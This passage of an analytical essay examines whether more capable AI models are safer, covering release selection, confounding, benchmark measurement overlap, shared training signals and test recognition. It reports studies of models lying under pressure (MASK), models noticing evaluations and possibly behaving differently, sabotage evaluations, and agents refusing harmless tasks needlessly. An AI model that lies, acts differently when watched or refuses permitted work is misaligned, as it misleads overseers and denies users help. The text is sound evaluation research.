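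Now suppose developers release a model only if its safety level is at least as high as its capability level. They release six models, and the correlation between the two levels among them is 0.5. If they instead choose from the same original models but release any whose two levels add up to at least 4, so that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, they again release six, but the correlation is −0.5.

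It's hard to say which rule is closer to what developers do. OpenAI's framework requires more precautions at higher capability, which resembles the rule that produces a positive correlation. But many of these precautions are safeguards around the model and don't require the model itself to behave better. For example, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI released with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports Jain as saying that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A fixed bar on safety alone wouldn't create a correlation where none existed, but it would usually weaken an existing one by removing the least safe models. Commercial pressure could have a different effect, since developers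 have little reason to release a model that is both weak and unsafe.

One missing model won't change a correlation across dozens of models much, but outsiders don't know how many are missing. Mint calls the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case, though it also reports that many of the known security incidents with agents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release. Those models would still be missing from a larger panel of released models.

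The choice of models can also affect the correlation. When Wang and colleagues expanded one of their panels from 21 models to 40, the magnitude of the correlation between capability and their misalignment measure fell from 0.45 to 0.16. The uncertainty interval for the larger panel includes the earlier estimate, so the change may be due to chance.

### When the effect depends on the training

So far, b has been the same for every model. But capability might help a model that has had good safety training and harm one that hasn't. A more capable model may be better at applying a safety rule to situations its training never covered. If it never learned the rule, it may use the same ability to finish its task by any means available. Statisticians call this effect modification, and the simplest way to represent it is to add a product term:

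$$S = a + bC + gT + dCT$$

Here a is a constant, and d is how much the effect of capability changes with each extra unit of training. Raising C by one unit now changes safety by b + dT. If b is 0.1 and d is 0.3, an extra unit of capability raises safety by 0.4 in models whose training is one unit above average, and lowers it by 0.2 in models whose training is one unit below. Training also works better on more capable models, since its effect is g + dC.

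With effect modification, capability has no single effect on safety. The coefficient b is the effect only for a model with average training. In a later panel where average training had risen by one unit, the average effect would be b + d, so studies from different years could report different effects and both be correct. A single correlation can also miss the modification entirely, because if C and T are jointly normal, the straight-line slope of safety on capability is b + gr whatever the value of d.

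Wang and colleagues computed correlations within each of six organisations that had at least four models. Some correlations were positive and others negative, and they averaged near zero. This could happen if the effect of capability depended on how each developer trains its models, but with so few models per organisation, it could also happen by chance.

### Is "raise capability" one intervention?

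Developers can't adjust capability directly, although the equations treat it as if they could. They can, for example, use more data, do more reinforcement learning, or give the model more thinking time, which means letting it write out more reasoning before it answers.

Switching to a newer model and giving an old one more time to reason can lead to similar scores in very different ways. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Terra had an error rate of 53.6% at low reasoning effort on OpenAI's internal set of error-inducing prompts. Replacing it with GPT-6.1 Terra at the same effort lowered the rate to 16.7%, and raising the old model's effort to the maximum lowered it to 22.3%. But a new model has different parameters and may have learned different habits in training, while extra reasoning time doesn't change the parameters. It would be surprising if both always had the same effect on safety.

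Epidemiologists have long argued about the same problem. In a passage that Pearl quotes, Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman of Harvard's School of Public Health object that studies of whether obesity shortens life don't specify how people's body mass index would change. They argue that different ways of reaching the same index could lead to different mortality. Someone who loses weight through exercise may live longer than someone who loses the same amount through diet. On this view, "the effect of obesity" isn't well defined, and researchers should ask about the effects of diet, exercise or soda.

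Some philosophers and statisticians turn the objection into a general rule. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* words it this way, that a variable is suitable for studying an effect only if there are well-defined interventions on it. These philosophers and statisticians disagree about which interventions count as well defined. Under a strict version of the rule, researchers should ask only whether a particular way of raising capability makes models safer, not whether capability in general does.

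Pearl replies that a variable's effect is separate from the side effects of whatever people do to change it. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas, but it still makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. He also thinks it is useful to know a variable's effect. If smoking had no effect on cancer, we could conclude without a test that higher cigarette taxes wouldn't reduce cancer rates. Similarly, if capability had no effect on safety, a developer could dismiss any proposal to make a model safer purely by making it more capable.

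Pearl's reply shows that a causal question about capability can make sense even if nobody can set capability directly. It is less clear that a capability score is enough like pressure for his argument to apply. Pressure has a physical definition that doesn't depend on how it was produced, whereas two models with the same capability score can be good at different things. Pearl accepts that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which should ideally be described by many factors.

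Total cholesterol combines types that have different relations to heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type increases. A capability score might likewise combine skill at noticing malicious instructions, which could make a model safer, with skill at working around obstacles, which could make it less safe.

For a decision about a particular model, it is therefore sensible to specify the intervention, such as doubling the pretraining data while leaving post-training unchanged. Researchers can also test whether capability has a general effect by raising the capability score by the same amount in several different ways. If safety changed by about the same amount each time, it would be reasonable to speak of one effect. If the changes differed widely, Hernán and Taubman's objection would apply in practice as well as in principle.

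### Can a capability score be a cause?

The capability score in Ren and colleagues' study is a weighted sum of benchmark results. Changing the weights would change every model's score without changing the models, so the score itself can't make them safer. If capability makes them safer, the cause must be some ability that the score reflects. Ren and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they write that a high correlation indicates a safety benchmark is measuring capabilities as a "latent upstream factor". "Latent" means that the factor isn't observed directly, and "upstream" suggests that it causes the results.

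Psychologists have argued about the same issue in human testing. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, describes two positions, drawing on work by Keith Markus and Denny Borsboom. According to the causal theory of measurement, a test measures an ability only if the ability causes the test results, much as a table's length causes the reading on a ruler. According to representativism, the questions are a sample of everything the ability covers, and the score summarises performance on them. Federiakin thinks that people who build benchmarks for language models mostly follow representativism without saying so.

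If a capability score is only a summary, saying that capability makes models safer is like saying that a student's grade average causes a good grade in chemistry. The average may predict the chemistry grade very well, but the grade came from knowing chemistry, working hard, or having good teachers.

The strong correlations between capability benchmarks could also arise without any single underlying ability, if developers who spend more on training improve many separate skills at once. In that case, the "latent factor" would mostly reflect shared training, and World A's C would be the same thing as World B's T. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which estimates latent capabilities from benchmark results, states that its model is purely observational and that this limits causal interpretation.

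A capability score can help identify a cause of safety without being one, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without making anyone ill. The score can do this only to the extent that it tracks something that itself affects safety, and comparing finished models can't establish that it does.

I think a better reply is to make the claim more specific, such as "Models that are better at telling a user's instructions from text planted in a web page are harder to hijack." This version includes a skill, a safety property and a plausible mechanism. Researchers could train that skill alone and see whether the models become harder to hijack. The result would be informative even if there is no such thing as general capability.

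## When the safety test also scores capability

If researchers train a model to distinguish a user's instructions from text planted in a web page, and its score on a safety test rises, the experiment shows that the training raised the score. But the model may be no safer, because the test might award points for the skill itself. This is measurement overlap, and it can remain even when an experiment removes every confounder. Researchers have to check the scoring rule to find it.

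### Two perfectly calibrated models

Calibration is the clearest case because a formula shows where the overlap comes from. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Calibration matters for safety because people may act on a wrong answer if the model sounds sure of it.

A common measure is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Take all the answers a model gives with confidence $c$, and let $p$ be the share that are right. The squared gap is $(1-c)^2$ for the right answers and $c^2$ for the wrong ones, so the average is

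$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p$$

Adding and subtracting $p^2$ splits this into two parts:

$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first part is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second part, the refinement term, depends only on how often the model is right, and falls from 0.25 to 0 as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1. Averaging the sum of the two parts over all the model's confidence levels gives its Brier score.

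Here are three imaginary models that each state the same confidence for every answer:

| Model | Confidence | Share right | Calibration error | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B scores much better because it is more accurate. Model C reports complete certainty but is wrong one time in ten. A calibration test should catch this overconfidence, yet C still scores much better than A.

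This explains why Ren and colleagues report two very different calibration results for chat models. The 95.5% correlation with accuracy is for Brier scores on MMLU, oriented so that higher is better. The 20.1% correlation is for the root mean square calibration error, which is the square root of the first part alone. The figures for image classifiers are similar, at 98.5% and 15.2%. So using the same models and answers, one researcher could report that more capable models are almost always better calibrated, while another could find little relationship.

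Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare calibration techniques on a single model. It causes problems when researchers use it to compare models that differ in accuracy.

### Knowing the truth and telling it

TruthfulQA has a similar problem. A model can lose a mark because it believes a common misconception, or because it knows the truth and says something else. Only the second is dishonest, but both lower the score equally. A model that learns more facts will therefore tend to score higher even if it is just as willing to lie.

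Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate honesty from accuracy. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers give the model a reason to misstate the fact and record what it says. They also ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief. They score honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with that belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. A model that states a falsehood it believes is therefore inaccurate but honest.

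Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy but −59.9% with honesty. Among ten well-known models, the share of examples on which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The scoring also seems to measure actual lying, since when the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases.

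The honesty score still overlaps with capability, but the overlap now favours weaker models. The score is one minus the share of lies, and a model with no consistent belief can't lie by this definition. The researchers report that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each contradict half of the beliefs they hold, but the small one has beliefs about 60% of the facts and the large one about 90%. The small model lies in 30% of cases and scores 0.70, while the large one lies in 45% and scores 0.55. They are equally honest about what they believe, so at least some of the −59.9% correlation could come from how the score is calculated. Counting only the cases where a model has a belief would remove this problem, and the researchers do that in a separate analysis of models' values.

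MASK still gives good reason to doubt that models become more honest as their TruthfulQA scores rise. It is much weaker evidence that capability makes models lie, because the models also differ in post-training.

### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP, which scores a model as less safe the more hazardous knowledge it has, is the extreme case of this overlap. Its strong negative correlation with capability would be the same whether or not the models shared that knowledge with anyone.

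The exam is still useful because hazardous knowledge is part of the risk from a model, especially if someone can steal the model or remove its safeguards. Researchers can also use the exam to check whether a technique such as unlearning has worked on a particular model. But the negative correlation isn't evidence that more capable models behave worse, because the exam tests knowledge rather than behavior.

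### Harmless because it failed

Tests of AI agents can reward incompetence. Many count a run as safe if no harm occurred, and an agent that can't use the software rarely does any harm.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, studied this with agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next action could be harmful. In one, a user has asked for a song, but the download requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user, and the unsafe one is to subscribe. An agent might also tap somewhere irrelevant, which is harmless but doesn't show caution. Tang and colleagues count this third outcome separately.

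AutoGLM 9B, the weakest of the eight agents tested at ordinary phone tasks, chose the safe action in 19.0% of cases, took an unsafe action in 9.5%, and did nothing useful in 71.5%. Counting every case without an unsafe action as harmless gives it a score of 90.5%, slightly higher than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest agent.

The scoring rule also changes the correlation with general phone ability. The first two correlations below are calculated from the rates that Tang and colleagues publish, and they report the third themselves.

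| What counts as safe | AutoGLM 9B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correlation with general ability, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe action | 90.5% | 89.6% | −0.01 |
| A safe action | 19.0% | 62.0% | 0.62 |
| A safe action, among cases with a relevant action | 66.7% | 85.7% | 0.24 |

By comparison, general ability correlates at 0.906 with taking any relevant action, safe or unsafe. Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices. Two agents with nearly equal general scores support this conclusion. When they took a relevant action, MobileAgent 3.5 acted safely 31.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 88.0% of the time. The correlation of 0.24 is weaker support because it depends heavily on one agent, AutoGLM, without which it would be 0.71.

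Another weakness of the third scoring rule is that it leaves out the moments when an agent did nothing useful, which differ from agent to agent. AutoGLM took a relevant action in only 28.5% of cases, and those may have been the easier ones. A fairer comparison would use only the moments when every agent took a relevant action.

The best evidence in the study comes from an intervention in which Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from 200 cases. This left the agents nearly blind, and the average rate of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Yet the agents looked safer, because the rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%.

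Other benchmarks now record failure separately. *SafeArena* (2025), which tests agents that browse the web, tracks refusals as well as completed harmful tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer harmful tasks than other models, partly because it refused more than half of the directly worded ones. *SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents, classes 12.5% of runs as "Incapable", meaning that the agent avoided harm by abandoning the task or refusing it needlessly.

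How much the classification matters depends on the agents. In *SABER*, counting 233 disputed refusals as safe lowered the overall harm rate only from 73.8% to 71.8% and barely changed the ranking of 13 models. This kind of overlap between safety and capability scoring should generally shrink as agents become able to do whatever the test requires, so it is most likely to affect panels that include weak agents.

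### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. If more capable models detect tests more often and behave more carefully when they do, safety scores will rise with capability even if behaviour outside tests stays the same. Unlike the Brier score, the scoring rule here may be sound, but it is applied to behaviour that isn't typical of the model.

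Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, looked for signs of this in simulated research work at an AI company. They found no sabotage by any of the four models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%.

These rates don't show that the Opus preview was worse at recognising tests, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, the preview did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 in some settings. A falling rate of mentions is therefore weak evidence that models are noticing fewer tests.

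Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion that comes from an unrealistic environment, such as fake-looking tool output, from suspicion that comes from the task itself. They largely eliminated the first kind. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell their simulation from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to spot because they were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. These scenarios may still represent a model's behaviour, because a model given the same task in real use would presumably be suspicious there too. The researchers expect more capable models to recognise tests more easily.

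It is less clear whether recognizing a test raises or lowers a model's safety score. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open-weight models, 24 of which could detect tests better than chance. They describe test scores as an optimistic upper bound on how safely a model behaves in use. But in one of their main results, presenting requests as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points, so a model that treats a test as hypothetical might look less safe than it is. They also attribute detection largely to training, so it doesn't have to increase with general capability. Test recognition could therefore distort the correlation between safety scores and capability in either direction, and researchers would have to measure its effect for each test.

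### Do safety tests agree with one another?

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking whether a test measures what its name suggests by comparing it with other tests. It should agree with tests of the same trait, even those that use different methods (convergent validity), and agree less with tests of different traits (discriminant validity). If two shyness questionnaires disagree with each other but both agree with a vocabulary test, at least one of them probably isn't measuring shyness.

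Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to their 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which 48 were usable in the main analyses. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other even when they were meant to measure different abilities. But for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks for the same concept had correlations near or below zero. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability tests than with each other, though some of the correlations with capability were negative.

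Desai and colleagues found that, ignoring signs, BBQ accuracy had a higher average correlation with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. This may be because poor reasoning can also lead to wrong answers on BBQ. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

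Weak agreement between BBQ and other bias tests is better evidence that BBQ partly measures capability than a single correlation with capability is. If reasoning made models less biased, the improvement should also appear on other bias tests, and their scores should then agree with BBQ's. Weak agreement isn't conclusive, because the other tests could be faulty, or "bias" could cover several unrelated habits. Desai and colleagues make a similar point about safety concepts in general, and they don't treat weak agreement as proof of poor tests.

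In one study, scores on different benchmarks correlated partly because the benchmarks shared a format. A regression predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When format was reduced to whether a test used a language model as the judge, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and concept no longer helped predict the correlation.

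This finding bears on *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the study in which three dimensions explained 77% of the variance across eight benchmarks. Item response theory estimates a model's level on a trait from its answers to individual questions. The study uses the formula

$$P(\text{safe answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's level, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from those below it. The researchers estimated a level for each model on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for the correlations between benchmarks. They named the three they found.

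| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks judge answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | An automatic text metric and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

The factors correspond exactly to the type of judge. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but it groups with TruthfulQA rather than with the other refusal tests. Given what Desai and colleagues found about format, some of this structure may come from the judges rather than the models. The item response researchers say that their factor names are only summaries and that they can't cleanly decide between two dimensions and three.

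The case against a single safety score doesn't depend on the exact number of factors. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its scores correlate negatively with those on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.67 to −0.77), though language models judge all three tests. A model that refuses more of everything will score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and lower on OR-Bench-Hard. Desai and colleagues found the same conflict between refusal and over-refusal tests.

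So the correlation between capability and "safety" depends on how someone weights the parts. Suppose that capability correlates at 0.8 with truthfulness and −0.4 with resistance to jailbreaks, and that the two safety scores are standardised and uncorrelated with each other. If truthfulness has weight $u$ and jailbreak resistance has weight $v$, the correlation of the combined score with capability is

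$$\frac{0.8u - 0.4v}{\sqrt{u^2 + v^2}}$$

With equal weights, the correlation is 0.28. Using the same models, doubling the weight on truthfulness raises it to 0.54, doubling the weight on jailbreak resistance lowers it to zero, and tripling that weight lowers it to −0.13. The causal question is also best asked about one property at a time, because an intervention that raised capability could improve one property and worsen another.

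### When competence is part of safety

Some of this overlap arguably belongs in the test. An agent that deletes the wrong files because it misread an instruction is unsafe, even if it was trying to do what the user asked. *SABER* supports this view, attributing a large share of harmful runs to agents that failed to work out from the project files what to avoid or how to do the job safely. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents notice, without being warned, that an ordinary request would have a harmful result, which requires understanding the situation.

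Removing capability from such a test could remove much of what makes it useful. Even the refinement term in the Brier score contains useful information. Model A above is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Suppose model D is also right 60% of the time, but it says 90% for half its answers and 30% for the rest, and is right at those rates. Both models have zero calibration error, but only D's user can tell from the stated confidence which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this difference, at 0.15 for D and 0.24 for A.

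The reply is right about tests of whether a system will cause harm in use. A hospital choosing an AI agent has good reason to care about accidents, whatever their cause. In the sense those tests measure, capability can cause a system to be safer by reducing its mistakes.

However, we can infer little from that effect about what a model does when it understands the harm and has a reason to go ahead anyway. Greater competence could reduce accidents without changing this behavior, or it could make the resulting harm worse. Wang and colleagues found that one measure from R-Judge, which tests how well models judge the safety of agents' recorded actions, had no significant additional association with jailbreak resistance.

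It therefore makes sense to keep competence in the test but report it separately. Tang and colleagues do this for phones with three outcomes, and MASK reports accuracy alongside honesty. *BARC-Bench* distinguishes agents that finish the task safely from those that stop and ask the user, though it counts both as safe. An agent that stopped to ask about every request would count as safe on every task, so its safety score would mean little without the share of tasks it completed.

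## Training that moves both scores at once

Safety scores can correlate with capability scores even when the safety test gives no credit for capability, because the same training often changes both. A shared training signal is any data, reward or effort in training that changes both scores.

### How one signal reaches two scores

Much of post-training relies on preference data. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a number, to predict these choices. The usual formula is

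$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. Reinforcement learning then makes answers with high rewards more likely.

Each answer gets a single reward that combines everything the judges care about. If they prefer a correct explanation of a tax rule to a wrong one, and a refusal to a recipe for poison, the reward favours both correctness and refusing. A developer who collects more or better comparisons can therefore improve accuracy and refusals in a single stage. Ren and colleagues point out that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training on their preferences may make a model far more capable as well as less hazardous. The two aims can also conflict, since a model will refuse harmless requests if judges reward caution too strongly.

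Developers increasingly use post-training to raise capability scores too. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that developers of chat models in early and mid-2023 cared more about human preference than about benchmarks, and that Meta's technical report on Llama 2 gave no benchmark results for its chat models. Later, developers including Meta explicitly designed post-training to improve benchmark performance.

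Post-training can also lower a capability score. In Ren and colleagues' data, Qwen1.5 72B scores higher than Qwen1.5 32B before post-training (2.14 vs. 1.91) but lower after it (0.76 vs. 0.93).

Developers with more money and staff tend to produce models that score higher on both safety and capability, because they can pay one team to write maths problems and another to attack the model before release. But a single developer with a fixed budget may have to trade one score against the other, because an engineer who spends a month on refusals can't spend it on coding.

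Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the developer matters for safety. They removed the part of each model's safety rank that its capability rank predicted, then measured how strongly the remainder depended on which organisation had built the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was 0.34 for their misalignment measure and 0.57 for jailbreak resistance. Among the more capable models, misalignment scores ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. Models of similar capability can therefore differ widely in safety, and these differences are partly associated with the developer. To be a confounder, though, the developer must also affect capability, which this evidence doesn't address. Wang and colleagues call the result an association and note that their capability score doesn't capture all of capability.

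Developers also filter the text they use for pretraining. A filter that removes spam and abusive forum threads leaves a higher share of careful prose, which could improve a model's exam scores and make it less likely to produce abuse. Other filters could move the scores in opposite directions. For example, removing papers on dangerous pathogens should improve a model's safety score on a test of hazardous knowledge but might lower its biology score.

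Fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's answers can pass on both skills and refusals. If the stronger model works through algebra step by step and declines to write malware, the small model can learn to do both. Models that imitate it more closely will then tend to score higher on both capability and safety tests. Several imitators of the same model also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

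Release date is a proxy for many training signals, because developers who train a model later can use better filters, more preference data and stronger models for it to imitate.

Finally, developers can train towards particular benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues quote a finding by staff at Hugging Face, which hosts a leaderboard of open models, that some fine-tuning datasets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is one of the twelve benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' capability score, and TruthfulQA is one of their safety benchmarks. A model trained on both could score higher on each without becoming more truthful, or much better at maths, outside the tests.

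### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much this kind of training affects capability scores. They call it "training on the test task", meaning any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding exam-style questions to the pretraining text. They distinguish it from leakage, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data.

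They took 56 base models, which have had pretraining but no declared fine-tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports started to mention such practices around then. To compare older and newer models at equal compute, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point on the log-compute scale where models start to beat guessing, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage for the same compute. It came to 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

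The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and tested them all again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the difference between the two groups shrank to about half a point on each test, which is not statistically significant.

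This wasn't because every model had reached a ceiling. Models with more compute still scored higher, and the formula fitted the MMLU results better, with R² rising from 0.943 to 0.989.

A second experiment shows more directly that practice can produce the advantage. The researchers took only older models, fine-tuned one copy of each on the practice material, and left the other unchanged. The practised copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the advantage newer models have over older ones. When both sets of copies then received further practice, the differences fell to 0.6 points. The copies were identical at the start, so differences in size or pretraining data can't explain these results.

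The newer models' advantage also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. ARC and HellaSwag, tests of school science and common sense, usually score a model by which full answer it gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When the researchers gave the same questions lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers removed the letters. The newer models seem to have been better at answering lettered questions, which doesn't mean they knew more.

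The adjustment worked less well on some harder tests. The newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems, and both remaining leads were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that their practice material matched these tests poorly. For example, MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. But a real improvement in the newer models could also explain the remaining leads.

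### From exam scores to safety scores

The results apply most directly to the capability side of the correlation. Six of the twelve benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' capability score also appear, at least in part, in the test-task study. After the adjustment, models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16. Changes this large could noticeably affect the capabilities correlation, although combining twelve benchmarks should reduce the effect of any one.

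Of the study's nine benchmarks, Ren and colleagues examine only GPQA under a safety heading. They include it because researchers have used it to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The newer models' advantage on GPQA fell from 1.4 points to 0.2 after the adjustment. But GPQA is a science exam, so this result is weak evidence of whether models refuse harmful requests or tell the truth.

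The results probably extend to safety benchmarks that look like exams. A model that has practised multiple-choice questions may appear to know more about weapons on WMDP and more about other subjects on MMLU. This would strengthen the negative correlation between WMDP safety scores and capability without changing the models' hazardous knowledge. It would also fit Desai and colleagues' finding that a shared format makes benchmarks correlate. Researchers could check this by giving a panel of models the same multiple-choice practice and recomputing the WMDP correlation.

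For refusals, the equivalent experiment would fine-tune every model on the same refusal examples and check whether the correlation with capability remains. This method assumes that the shared fine-tuning is enough to make differences in earlier training stop mattering. The older models' recovery on MMLU supports that assumption for exam questions. Differences in refusal training might be harder to remove, since some developers may have taught their models when to refuse and others only to refuse certain words.

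Letting every model practise before an exam is fair because the exam measures what a model can do. A safety test often measures what a model will do as released, and refusal training would change that behaviour. The experiment would therefore test a different question, whether more capable models become safer than others when all receive the same safety training. This is closer to the causal question than a correlation across released models is, and the answer could be yes even if the original correlation were zero.

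Suitable material could also be hard to get. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn in the 2024 version of their paper that task data may be expensive or unavailable, and that training on proprietary data could be hard to correct for. Both problems seem likely with safety training at the largest developers. The study also includes no models from after mid-2024, so its estimates may not hold for current models.

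### Before and after post-training

Ren and colleagues' base models offer a partial check on how much of the correlation comes from post-training. Each of their 26 chat models has a counterpart of the same size and family among their 27 base models, and the only extra base model is Yi 9B. If the correlations came entirely from differences in post-training, the base models shouldn't show them.

| Safety test | Base models | Chat models |
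|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 70.3% | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA, truth of written answers | 74.7% | 32.8% |
| MT-Bench | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Sycophancy | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, all subjects | −90.6% | −88.6% |
| HarmBench, direct harmful requests | −65.5% | −18.2% |
| HarmBench, human jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 30.8% | −37.3% |
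| MACHIAVELLI, ethical violations | 8.3% | −52.9% |

Many of the strongest correlations already appear in the base models, so post-training can't fully explain them. It may have strengthened some, such as those for multiple-choice TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, but with so few models the increases could easily be due to chance.

The correlation between sycophancy and capability is almost the same before post-training as after it. This is the most surprising result, because preference training is an obvious possible cause of sycophancy, since judges may like answers that agree with them. But the test may measure something different in base models. A base model continues text, and a more capable one may be better at predicting that the next speaker will agree.

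The refusal results changed much more. Base models have had no refusal training, so the success of a harmful request probably depends largely on whether the model is competent enough to answer it. This would explain why more capable base models do worse on HarmBench. In chat models, the correlation for direct requests is indistinguishable from zero. Developers of more capable models may have trained them harder to refuse, which would offset the effect of competence. Or refusal training may have varied between developers for reasons unrelated to capability, which would also weaken the correlation.

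Post-training can also affect two measures of the same property differently. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability rose when models chose between answers, but fell by more than half when they wrote their own answers and a judge scored only whether those were true. A researcher who looked only at the multiple-choice version would conclude that post-training made little difference.

Some developers now do part of the work of post-training during pretraining, so the base models are an imperfect comparison. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the Qwen1.5 pretraining data include instruction data, which are examples of requests with suitable responses, and that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining text by testing alternatives on benchmarks. Twelve of Ren and colleagues' 27 base models come from these three families. Computing the base-model correlations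 without those 12 would show whether the pattern depends on such practices, though only 15 models would remain.

Even without any instruction data, the quality of the pretraining text could affect both scores. But one of Ren and colleagues' figures limits how far this can go. Among the base models, the capability score has a rank correlation of 96.5% with training compute. Consider some feature of the recipe, such as a better text filter, that is unrelated to compute. Compute accounts for 0.965², or about 93%, of the variance in capability ranks, and only the other 7% is left for everything unrelated to it. The filter's correlation with capability can therefore be at most

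$$\sqrt{1 - 0.965^2} \approx 0.26$$

If the filter alone made capability and safety correlate, their correlation couldn't exceed 0.26 either, but the correlation for multiple-choice TruthfulQA is 0.697. The 0.26 limit is approximate, because it assumes linear relationships between ranks and the 96.5% comes from a small panel. Still, it suggests that a shared signal strong enough to explain the TruthfulQA correlation would have to grow with compute. That could happen if the developers who could afford the most compute also had the best data, or if training on more text taught models both general skills and the answers to TruthfulQA.

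### Confounder or mediator?

A training variable that is related to both capability and safety isn't always a confounder. It can also be a mediator. Take the amount of preference data that a developer collects for each model, and suppose that more preference data makes a model safer. There are two simple ways in which it could be related to capability:

- capability ← preference data → safety property
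- capability → preference data → safety property

In the first case, the developer sets the amount of preference data in advance, and more data improves both capability and safety. In the second, the developer sees how capable each model is after pretraining and collects more preference data for the more capable ones, perhaps because they are worth more or because company policy requires it.

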